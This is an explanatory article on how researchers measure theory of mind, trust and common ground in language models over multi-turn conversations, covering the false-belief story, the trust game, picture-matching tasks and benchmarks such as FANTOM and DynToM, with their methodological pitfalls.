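# Measuring Theory of Mind, Trust and Mutual Understanding in Language Models over Multi-Turn Conversations

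## What theory of mind, trust and mutual understanding mean in a conversation

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. People ask these assistants for advice, work through problems with them and let them book, buy and send things. How well this goes depends partly on theory of mind, trust and mutual understanding, which psychologists and economists were measuring in people long before language models existed. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, and to use it. Trust is willingness to depend on a partner when you would lose something if they let you down. Mutual understanding rests on common ground, which is the knowledge that partners in a conversation share and know they share.

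Ordinary conversation involves theory of mind, mutual understanding and trust together. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel her Friday train to Leeds because of the rail strike, but the assistant has just read that the union called the strike off that morning. She never says she believes the strike is still on, so the assistant has to infer it, and should tell her the news before cancelling anything. She then decides to travel after all, but asks for "the late one". Two trains could fit that description, so the assistant asks whether she means the 18:40 or the 21:10. She says the 18:40, the assistant repeats the time, and both can then use "the late one" to mean that train. Finally, the assistant offers to buy the ticket, which is non-refundable. She can trust it to go ahead, or check the train and price herself on the rail company's site.

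Inferring her mistaken belief about the strike takes theory of mind. Settling which train she means by "the late one" is grounding, which means building and checking common ground. Her decision about whether to let the model buy the ticket is a matter of trust. Any of these can go well while the others go badly. A model might infer the mistaken belief correctly and cancel the train anyway, which is why researchers separate literal theory of mind (predicting or describing a mental state) from functional theory of mind (changing one's own behaviour to suit the partner). It might also settle the departure time without recognising what she thinks about the strike. And she might have poor reasons for letting it buy the ticket. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), cites research in which people trusted machines more when the machines kept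 to social etiquette, which doesn't show whether a machine will buy the right ticket.

A model can correctly infer what a user believes without the user being aware of it, but common ground requires both parties, since it consists of what they both know they share.

### The false-belief story

According to Leslie (1994), the primate researchers David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978 for the ability to predict, explain and interpret behaviour in terms of mental states. The classic test for it is a short story. The best-known version comes from *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted it from earlier work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The test question is where Sally will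 look for the marble when she comes back.

The right answer is the basket. A child who tracks only the marble's location will say the box. To say the basket, the child has to keep track of Sally's outdated belief as well as the marble's actual location. The test depends on the marble having moved, because otherwise both ways of thinking would give the same answer.

In Wimmer and Perner's original story, a boy called Maxi has some chocolate that his mother moves from one cupboard to another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that none of the three- to four-year-olds in the original sample pointed to the correct cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. For the Sally version, The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* reports that most non-autistic children succeed by age four. The ages do not quite match, which may suggest that how a story is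 told can affect the score.

The user with the train is in Sally's position, and the cancelled strike corresponds to the moved marble. But nobody asks the model what she believes, and her belief changes as soon as she hears the news, whereas Sally's stays the same throughout the story. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) makes this kind of change central, defining theory of mind as the problem of "dynamically learning" how another agent thinks and arguing that a machine's version should update continually with experience. By that definition, the false-belief story covers a fairly small part of the ability.

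### The trust game

A standard definition of trust in research on organisations, which UC San Diego's *Trust* page reproduces, is the willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party" in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. In 1995, the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe turned trust into a game played with money. The two players, a trustor and a trustee, each start with $10 and don't learn who the other is. The trustor may send any part of their $10. The experimenter triples that sum and passes it to the trustee, who then returns as much or as little of it as they like.

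If the trustor sends *s* dollars and gets *r* back, the trustor finishes with 10 − *s* + *r* and the trustee with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. A trustor who sends $5 has $5 left, and the trustee, who receives $15, holds $25. If the trustee returns $7, they end with $12 and $18, both more than the $10 they started with. If the trustee returns nothing, they end with $5 and $25. The trustor comes out ahead only when *r* is larger than *s*, which means the trustee gives back more than a third of the tripled money. EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, describes the extreme case, in which a trustor who sends the full $10 has nothing left, faces a trustee with $40, and depends entirely on that person.

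EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* reports that 30 of the 32 trustors in the original experiment sent money, $5.16 on average, and five sent everything. A selfish trustor who expected a purely selfish trustee to keep it all would have sent nothing. Sending money was a real risk, since of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, while another twelve returned more than the trustor had sent. The players were anonymous and played once, so neither reputation nor fear of punishment can explain why trustors sent money. Those conditions also make the game a poor model of conversation, in which people learn about each other as they go.

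The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, and the amount returned is a measure of trustworthiness, but both also reflect other things. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that sending money is a bad investment, and that some people may send it for the pleasure of being kind. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that playing against a simulated partner significantly affected how much people sent. Replacing one of the two players with a language model will therefore probably have an effect of its own.

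What the game measures depends on which role the model plays. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) made the model the trustor in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* They gave versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 a character to play, told the model it had $10 and asked how many whole dollars it would send to the trustee, who starts with nothing in their variant. The amount bears on the model's trust in its partner, though strictly it shows how the model plays that character. The definition of trust also requires that the trustor would lose something if let down, and it is not obvious what the model could lose, since the dollars exist only in the prompt.

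A person's trust in a model is a separate quantity, and the user's decision about the train ticket is an example of it. Researchers can ask people how much they trust an assistant, and they can also observe reliance, which means acting on what a partner says, regardless of reported feelings about the partner. The two results may differ. Researchers have also given trust questionnaires to models. Because a single conversation can involve trust in both directions, readers can't tell from "trust was high" alone who trusted whom. For example, if the user says that her manager has approved a first-class fare, the model has to take her word for it or ask for confirmation, and she has to decide whether to take the model's word about the strike.

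### Common ground and the picture-matching task

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases. One partner presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The utterance joins their common ground only after it has been accepted. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers no. On this account, Alan had not managed to ask his question when he first spoke, because Barbara had not yet understood it.

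How much evidence of understanding conversation partners need depends on what they are doing. They aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Booking a non-refundable ticket calls for a stricter criterion than small talk. The evidence is usually an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", an appropriate next turn (an answer, if the last turn was a question) or continued attention. A text chat with a model has no gaze or nods, so the evidence comes mostly from the next turn. That evidence can mislead because, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) observe in *Referring as a collaborative process*, a listener who carries on without objecting signals that she believes she has understood, and she may be wrong.

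Their experiment is the classic measure of common ground. Eight pairs of students sat with a screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 cards, which showed abstract figures with no agreed names, made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle called a tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times with the cards in a new order each time.

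In an experiment reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), directors described figures to their partners over repeated rounds. In the first round, one director described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the last, the director called it "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors went from an average of 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 turns per figure to about one, while only 2% of placements were wrong over the whole experiment. Following earlier psychologists, the paper calls a name that two partners have settled on in this way a conceptual pact.

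Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier finding that speakers shortened their descriptions over repeated references only if their listeners could talk back. The shortening seems to come from the exchange, not simply from practice, so a test without that exchange leaves out much of what it is meant to measure.

### Three arrangements called "multi-turn"

Published tests of models use the label "multi-turn" for at least three different set-ups, and only one of them lets the partner answer back.

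In some tests, the model reads a finished transcript and answers questions about it. A tester could paste in the conversation about the train and ask what the user believed about the strike. ToMATO, a 2025 benchmark that van Duijn and colleagues describe, for example, uses multiple-choice questions about conversations between two other models. The model reads many turns but takes part in none of them. Taking part matters even for people. Zeng and colleagues cite a 1989 study of the picture-matching task in which matchers did better than people who overheard the conversation, because the matchers could agree on meanings with the director as they went.

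With a fixed script, the tester writes the user's messages in advance and sends them one by one, whatever the model replies. Every model gets the same messages, so the models are easy to compare. But the script can't adapt when a model does something sensible that the tester did not foresee. If the model asks "the 18:40 or the 21:10?" and the next scripted line is "thanks, please book it", the question goes unanswered and grounding fails through no fault of the model. A model that guesses which one the user wants may even appear to do better than one that asks.

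In a live exchange, the partner reads each reply and responds to it. Zeng and colleagues ran the picture-matching task this way with photographs of baskets, pairing people and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in every combination of director and matcher. The 89 pairs each completed four rounds, typing as many messages as they wished. Because no two conversations are alike, part of the difference between two scores may come from the partner. Of these arrangements, only the live exchange is a multi-turn test in the strict sense, in which later messages depend on what the model said earlier.

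### Validity, reliability and what lies behind behaviour

Validity is whether a score reflects the property it is said to measure. The usual threat to validity is that something else could produce the same score. A child might fail the Sally story because it is long and complicated, even if they have no particular difficulty with beliefs. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a check that the psychologist Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of an object in its place, Anne moves the object, and the child has to say where it will be in the picture. This story is about as hard to follow as the original, but it involves an outdated photograph, so the child doesn't need to think about anyone's mind. A child who passes this test and fails the original probably has trouble with beliefs in particular.

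Tests of common ground need a similar control. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment should hold the information constant and vary only whether it is shared. If a model mentions the 18:40 without explaining it, it may be drawing on common ground or repeating a detail from its input. A tester could tell these apart by giving the model the same detail in two conversations, one with a user who knows it and one with a user who doesn't, and checking whether the model explains it to the user who doesn't.

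A further problem with language models is that they may have learned the answer to the false-belief story along with the story, because both are all over the internet and so probably in the training data.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give about the same score. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that changes as slight as word order or a comma can also alter the output. Mannekote and colleagues removed almost all of the randomness to make their results replicable. This makes the answer to one wording more consistent but reveals little about how the model would answer a different wording. A consistent score may also not be valid, because a model that has memorised the Sally story could answer "the basket" every time without inferring what Sally believes.

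All of these measures record behaviour, such as what someone says, sends or arranges, and similar behaviour can have different causes. Van Duijn and colleagues note that similar scores from children and language models do not show that similar processes produced them. A single success or failure also does not settle whether someone has a capacity, since a child may fail the Sally story merely because she misunderstood the question. These tests do not settle whether a model has beliefs about its partner, or expectations that the partner could disappoint. Saying that a model "infers" a user's mistake can be a convenient way to predict what it will do, much like saying that a thermostat switches on the heating because it finds the room too cold.

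## When a single response is not enough

A multi-turn test takes more resources than a single question and is harder to interpret, so a tester should first check whether one response would be enough. It might be for the user who wrongly believes the rail strike is still on. The tester can give the model her request to cancel the train, along with the news that the strike is off, and see whether it tells her before it cancels anything. One response cannot show whether she and the model would both keep taking "the late one" to mean the 18:40, because that depends on how they settled on the name, and what she said in that exchange depends on what the model said to her.

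### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) precisely defined literal and functional theory of mind and argued that most theory-of-mind benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure only the literal kind. Testers can usually assume that a person who foresees what a partner will do will also act on it. But a language model may predict well when asked, then choose its own move as if it had made no prediction.

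The measure of literal theory of mind is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted. In the games that Riemer and colleagues used, this is simply the percentage of moves the model got right, though the definition also covers predictions about beliefs, goals or emotions. The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, which is what the model loses by not playing the best strategy against this particular partner. If the best strategy earns *b*ₜ points in round *t* and the model earns *r*ₜ, then over *T* rounds

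regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Dividing by *T* gives the average loss per round, which is zero for a perfect player. In more complex tasks, where nobody knows the best strategy, testers can compare total points instead.

In the simplest experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always played Rock, playing Paper would earn 1 point a round. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses equally often, so it averages 0 points a round, a regret of 1 point compared with always playing Paper. Random play is sensible against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it gives up a certain win against this one.

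Llama-2 70B, released by Meta in 2023, correctly predicted 96.8% of its partner's moves but still lost 0.97 points a round, about as much as it would have lost by playing at random. The table compares it with two other models and a simple learning program that started with no information about the payoffs or its partner.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Points lost per round | Points it would have lost by acting on its predictions |
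|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B (2025) | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

These models are old, and the Llama-2 figure comes from a version that was not trained to follow instructions. The chat version predicted slightly worse (92.1%) and played slightly better, losing 0.86. The newest model in the comparison, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. It played about as well as the learning program but predicted far fewer of its partner's moves, so it would have ranked below Llama-2 on a test of prediction alone.

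The model did not succeed with every partner. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, it lost 0.91 points a round at rock-paper-scissors, while the learning program lost 0.22. In a game that rewards coordination, the model did better than the program with the same kind of partner. These results show that prediction and adaptation do not always go together, but even this model is nearly two years old, so the results are no guide to how well current models adapt.

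Functional theory of mind can sometimes be tested with a single response. A tester could paste in a record of 50 rounds against a partner who always plays Rock, ask for one move and check whether the model plays Paper. This works because the partner would have played Rock whatever the model did. A multi-turn test is needed when the partner reacts to the model. For a tit-for-tat partner, a pasted record would only show how it reacted to someone else. Persuasion also needs a multi-turn test, because the partner's views change in response to the model's arguments.

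A tester also needs a task on which adapting to the partner improves the score. To check for this, Riemer and colleagues suggest taking the best strategy against one partner, playing it against a randomly chosen partner, and measuring how far it falls short of the best strategy against that partner. For example, the best reply to Rock is Paper. Playing Paper gives up nothing against Rock, 1 point against Paper (a tie instead of a win) and 2 points against Scissors (a loss instead of a win), which averages 1 point a round. If this average is close to zero, one strategy suits every partner, and adding turns will not show whether a model can adapt.

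### Better story scores, similar conversations

If a model can predict what a person thinks without adapting to it, a method that raises the model's score on story questions may not improve its conversations. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried four such methods on two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* One prompt had the model anticipate what the user might need next, and another had it consider what the user already knew. They also trained both models on theory-of-mind stories with correct answers, and trained Llama alone by rewarding correct answers to such questions.

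No method produced a statistically significant gain on goal-oriented tasks, where a simulated user wanted a maths answer, some code or an edited document. Overall accuracy on the question-answering benchmark changed by −1.8 to +0.3 percentage points. Results were somewhat better for emotional support. In simulated counselling conversations, either prompt raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58. But training by reward lowered Llama's ethics rating on a second set of support conversations from 5.92 to 5.52.

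Gong and colleagues also had 100 people discuss a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis, over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked replies from the original model and its modified versions without knowing which was which. They showed no consistent preference (*p* = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). The top-ranked reply continued the conversation, so all the versions answered the same history and nobody had a whole conversation with any one of them. This design could have missed a benefit that builds up over several turns.

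GPT-4o improved only slightly on stories. Its score on one set of questions rose from 49% to at most 52%, and on another set the prompt about the user's knowledge slightly lowered both models' scores. An improvement that small might go unnoticed in conversation even if it carried over fully. The result for Llama trained by reward is more informative because its gain on story questions was large, from 60.5% to 80.6%. It still showed no significant gain on goal-oriented tasks, and participants ranked it first 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the original.

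Theory of mind may still be useful in conversation, even if it isn't what limits a model on a college maths question. The gain in emotional support may instead come from tone, because the prompt about anticipating needs included an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise empathy ratings by itself.

### One instruction in several pieces

Much of the evidence that conversation changes what models can do comes from tasks with no obvious social content. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight,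 then supplies the production rate, the target and the melting rate, with at most one piece per turn.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several turns. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which might have lost information. To test this, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list, and scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original wording. On the maths problems, GPT-4o scored 93.8 with the original, 91.9 with the list and 67.9 with the pieces spread over several turns, so rewording accounts for about 2 of the 26 points it lost. The models also had one advantage in the multi-turn conversations, because they could attempt an answer at every turn and succeeded if any attempt was correct.

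In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, the problem already appeared in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when the instruction was split over two turns. A tester who only wants to detect it therefore doesn't need a long conversation.

Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each setting and scored every run from 0 to 100. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models could mostly still do the tasks but did them much less dependably.

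The measures are somewhat biased towards that conclusion. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then solves the problem in only three runs, its aptitude is still 100, and the entire decline counts as unreliability. The plain average is easier to interpret, as it would fall from 100 to 30.

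Newer models do better, but their accuracy still drops. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran the test on newer models in early 2026 and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their own version that September in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the instructions lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Because these are points rather than percentages of the original score, they are not directly comparable with the 33%.

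GPT-4o's average score over the six tasks fell by about 28 points in Laban and colleagues' original run and 19 in the 2026 run, which made the model's output less random and scored only the final answer. This difference is larger than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, so comparing models requires running them all in the same set-up.

Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations of up to seven turns in which the user adds details, revises them and switches tasks. Each conversation ends at the original problem, so the original answer is still correct. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems but only from 86% to 80% on software repair, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 86% to 84%. On the maths problems, all nine models, strong and weak, scored between 73.5% and 83%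 in these conversations. They may share a weakness, or turning the problems into conversations may have made some of them ambiguous for any reader. Three models scored zero on software repair, but Tack and colleagues report that agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their allowance of 100 tool calls per turn, and a zero reached that way is poor evidence that a model lost track of the user.

It is debatable how much these drops reflect failures of mutual understanding. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes them to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and reports that performance improves significantly when a separate component first rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on those first answers. If a model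 has been told only that Jay is preparing for a snowball fight, asking how many snowballs he wants would be grounding, whereas guessing would skip that step. But a model could also do badly because it handles any long conversation badly, whoever the partner is.

### More turns or more draws

Some behaviour may take time to appear, which is another reason to test over several turns. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. A user simulator held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four 2024 models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the cases first appeared after turn 1.

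The behaviours affect how people see a model. In a separate experiment with 1,101 people, those who talked to a version of Gemini that showed many of these behaviours rated it 4 out of 5 for human likeness on average, while those who talked to a version that showed few rated it 3.25. Ibrahim and colleagues take the fact that some behaviours first appear late in a conversation as evidence that multi-turn testing is necessary, but the same pattern can arise when nothing changes during the conversation.

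Suppose a behaviour has a 10% chance of appearing in each turn, regardless of what came before. In five-turn conversations, it appears in turn 1 10% of the time and at least once 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of the time. Among the conversations where it appears, it therefore first appears in turn 1 about 24% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.41) and in a later turn about 76% of the time. Most first appearances come after turn 1 because there are four more turns in which the behaviour can occur, not because the earlier turns made it more likely.

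For any constant chance *p*, the share of first appearances that come after turn 1 of 5 is

1 − *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵).

This is more than half whenever *p* is below about 48%. Only two of the behaviours, validating the user and using first-person pronouns, appeared in over half of the messages from all four models. For most of the others, constant rates would produce roughly the same result, with most first appearances coming late.

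A better check is to compare how often the behaviour occurs in turn 1 and turn 5. If it occurs in 10% of replies both times, the conversation has not made it more likely. A tester can also compare one five-turn conversation with five separate one-turn conversations, which give the behaviour the same number of chances to occur. If the rate is constant, a single-turn test is enough to estimate how many users will encounter the behaviour during a longer conversation, since the 41% above can be calculated from the 10%.

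Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to be humanlike if the previous one had been. This is better evidence that earlier turns matter, but differences between conversations could also explain it. Suppose half the conversations are friendly chats, where each reply has a 30% chance of containing the behaviour, and half are about planning a trip, where the chance is 5%. Overall, 17.5% of replies contain the behaviour. Immediately after a reply that contains it, the figure rises to about 26%, because most such replies come from friendly chats, even though no turn has influenced the next. In the study, the behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. To rule out this explanation, a tester would have to compare turns within the same kind of conversation. Any dependence between turns also affects the margin of error.

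### What a single response does better

A single-response test gives every model exactly the same input. It also lets a tester change one fact, such as whether the user has already heard that a strike has been called off, and leave everything else the same. In a live exchange, that change affects what the user writes and then how the model answers. By the third turn, the conversations with and without the change may differ in many ways.

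Single responses also vary less from run to run than conversations do. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's unreliability at the lowest randomness setting was 2.8 points when it received the full instruction and about 30 when the instruction came in pieces. A tester therefore needs more conversations than single responses to measure an average with the same precision. Simulated conversations cost roughly 2.5 cents each, based on about $5,000 for more than 200,000 of them. Conversations with people cost more. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for conversations of 10 to 20 minutes, or between $3 and $7 each.

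Single questions can also explain a failure in a longer test. Llama-2's losses at rock-paper-scissors could have meant that it failed to predict its partner, and only asking it directly for a prediction showed that it could. A prediction may also be all that is needed when a person will make the decision. For example, a negotiator might only want an assistant to say what the other side is likely to accept. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind can be enough in such cases, but add that people would often find a recommendation useful too.

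### Separating adaptation from trouble with a long conversation

When a model does badly over many turns, the tester has to find out whether it failed to adapt to its partner or struggled with a long input. The tester can't distinguish these explanations by putting all the pieces of an instruction into one message, because that removes both the exchange and the length.

In some conversations, Laban and colleagues had a simulated user give the model a task in pieces and then restate everything in one final message. Over four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6 with this recap, 59.1 without it, and 90.9 when it received all the pieces at once from the start. Because the recap put everything the model needed in the latest message, forgetting what the user said can't easily explain the 14-point gap between 76.6 and 90.9. Something in the earlier conversation probably got in the way.

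The model's own earlier replies are an obvious possible cause of the drop in scores. Li and colleagues replaced each of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, which recovers only a small part of the drop. To check whether the gain came from making the conversation much shorter, they took 264 of the conversations and repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain in these conversations was 6.8 points with the repetition and 6.9 without it. The effect varied greatly between tasks. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calling software functions but fell by 13.3 on writing code, where earlier drafts presumably help.

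A tester can also give the model the correct prediction and see whether it still plays badly. Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B, a 2024 model, what its rock-paper-scissors partner was about to play. It still lost 0.24 points a round, three times as much as the learning program, so it must have had trouble using the information. They suspected that the prompt was too long. Telling the model to maximise its points and leaving out the table of payoffs reduced the loss to 0.10. But leaving out the record of earlier rounds, which would have shortened the prompt far more, raised the loss to 1.28, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

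To isolate social adaptation, the tester should change the partner and keep the length the same. In games where partners describe things to each other, the tester can also fix the total number of words and vary only the number of turns. In the train example, the tester could write two conversations with the same number of turns and almost the same wording. In one, the user mentions that she has heard the strike is off, and in the other she mentions something irrelevant. Both end with the same request to cancel. A model that adapts will tell only the second user that the strike is off. If it tells neither, the tester can cut the second conversation down to her final message and try again. If the model now tells her, the length was probably the problem. If it still cancels without telling her, it probably failed to take account of what she believes.

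## Testing whether a model keeps track of what others think

The simplest way to test theory of mind over several turns is to give the model a conversation between other speakers and ask it what they believe, want or feel at different points. These observer tests measure only literal theory of mind, but they let the tester decide in advance who knows what.

### Building a belief table

The tester first decides what each person in the conversation will and won't find out. Someone can leave the room, miss a message or start with private information. The tester then writes the conversation, or has a model write it, and records in a table what each person believes after every turn. Both the questions and the answer key come from this table.

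Suppose Ana and Ben are catching the same train and texting about which platform it leaves from. Ana remembers that it was platform 2 last week, but Ben has just looked at the departure board.

| Turn | What happens | Ana believes | Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana writes that the train leaves from platform 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | Ben replies that the board shows platform 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | Ana writes that she is on her way to platform 5, and then her phone dies | 5 | 5 |
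| 4 | Ben writes that the train has moved to platform 8, but the message doesn't reach Ana | 5 | 8 |

After turn 4, the tester could ask what Ben believes now, what Ana believed earlier or what Ana believes now. A model could answer the first two questions without keeping track of what anyone thinks.

| Question | Right answer | Last platform mentioned | First platform mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
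| Which platform does Ben believe it is now? | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Which platform did Ana believe it was at turn 1? | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Which platform does Ana believe it is now? | 5 | 8 | 2 |

The question about Ana's present belief is the only one that a model can't answer correctly with either shortcut. It also meets two criteria that *FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) took from psychology: the belief has to differ from what the model has read to be true, and no simpler process, such as matching words, should be enough to find the answer.

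The tester could also ask when Ana changed her mind. The answer is turn 2, but a model could find it by looking for the first message that contradicts an earlier one. To catch this, the tester can write a second version in which Ben's first message doesn't arrive either and Ana sets off for platform 2. The messages still contradict each other, but Ana never changes her mind.

The timing of a question matters too. If the tester stops the conversation after turn 2 and asks what Ana believes, the answer is 5, but a model could get this right by repeating the last platform mentioned. If the tester asks several questions during the conversation, the model reads the earlier ones before answering the later ones. To keep the answers independent, the tester can ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation.

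*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately links its questions. It asks 1,976 questions over the course of 591 stories, and the model often learns whether its last answer was right. Of the 399 stories that need no pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question right in 93%, GPT-5.4 in 87% and people in 76%. Both models are much newer than those in most observer tests. But a hint after a wrong answer can help with the next question, so later answers partly reflect how well a model uses corrections.

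### People who miss part of the conversation

Kim and colleagues had an early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, write 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey fetches a coffee while her friends discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model being tested then has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, once in its own words and once by choosing between two answers. It also has to list everyone who could name the breed, and answer yes or no for each person. Finally, it is told the breed and asked who knows it, again with a list and a yes or no for each person. The test has about 10,000 questions of these six types.

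All six question types depend on who heard what, so a model contradicts itself if it says Kailey doesn't know the breed but lists her among those who do. Kim and colleagues therefore reported how often a model answered every question about the same piece of information correctly. Graduate students did so for 28 of 32 sets (87.5%), although they skipped the free-form and yes/no questions. Even when prompted to think step by step, GPT-4 did so for only 26.6% of sets in June 2023 and 14.8% that October.

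All-or-nothing scoring reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it also makes small weaknesses look large. If a model has an independent 80% chance of answering each of six questions correctly, it will get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

Later models do much better. In *XToM* (2025), a multilingual version of the test, GPT-4o answered 83% to 94% of the belief questions correctly, depending on the language, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 33% to 52% correctly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn report that reasoning models also do much better than most others on the linked questions. They think these models find the right answer more dependably, rather than reason about minds in a new way.

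### Beliefs that change

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, which tests whether models can follow how a character's beliefs and other mental states develop. For each of 1,100 pairs of characters, GPT-4 Turbo planned how a character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions would change over five scenes. It then wrote dialogue to match, and human raters removed the weaker material. About 28% of the 78,100 questions are about a single scene. The rest are about whether something changed between two scenes, why it changed, or how it developed over all five.

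Ten graduate students averaged 77.7% on a sample of the questions. The ten models averaged 33.0%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 64.0%. The models' average includes 7.2% for DeepSeek-V2, a score low enough to suggest that the model often failed to answer in the required format.

GPT-4o beat the students on every type of question about a single scene except those about beliefs, where it scored 80.9% to their 83.8%. On questions about how beliefs changed, it scored 44.5% to their 77.6%. The single-scene questions may be easier than they look, because some of the wrong options in belief questions are emotions or actions, which a model can rule out from the wording alone. A tester can fix this by offering only beliefs as options.

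Xiao and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's answers about change were consistent with its answers about the separate scenes. It correctly identified how beliefs changed in 29% of cases, but in more than half of those (16% of all cases) it got at least one of the underlying beliefs wrong. Scoring the linked questions together, as Kim and colleagues did, would have exposed this inconsistency.

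The length of the stories probably caused some of the difficulty. In longer stories with seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of questions about changes between the third and fourth scenes. When Xiao and colleagues cut everything after the fourth scene, its score on these questions rose to 47%.

*DynToM*'s questions about change cover both old and new beliefs. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests the two separately, using a test called DToM-Track. Two copies of Llama 3 70B talked to each other, each writing down a private thought before it spoke. At a planned turn, one received an instruction to change its mind. For example, a customer who thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. A program recorded when each belief appeared and what it replaced, much like the table for Ana and Ben.

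The test has 5,794 multiple-choice questions. The scores are averages for six models, the best of which was Llama 3.3 70B from 2024. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Type of question | Average score |
|---|---|
| When a belief changed | 67.5% |
| Belief after the change | 63.9% |
| State of mind at a given turn | about 50% |
| What one speaker thinks the other believes | 47.2% |
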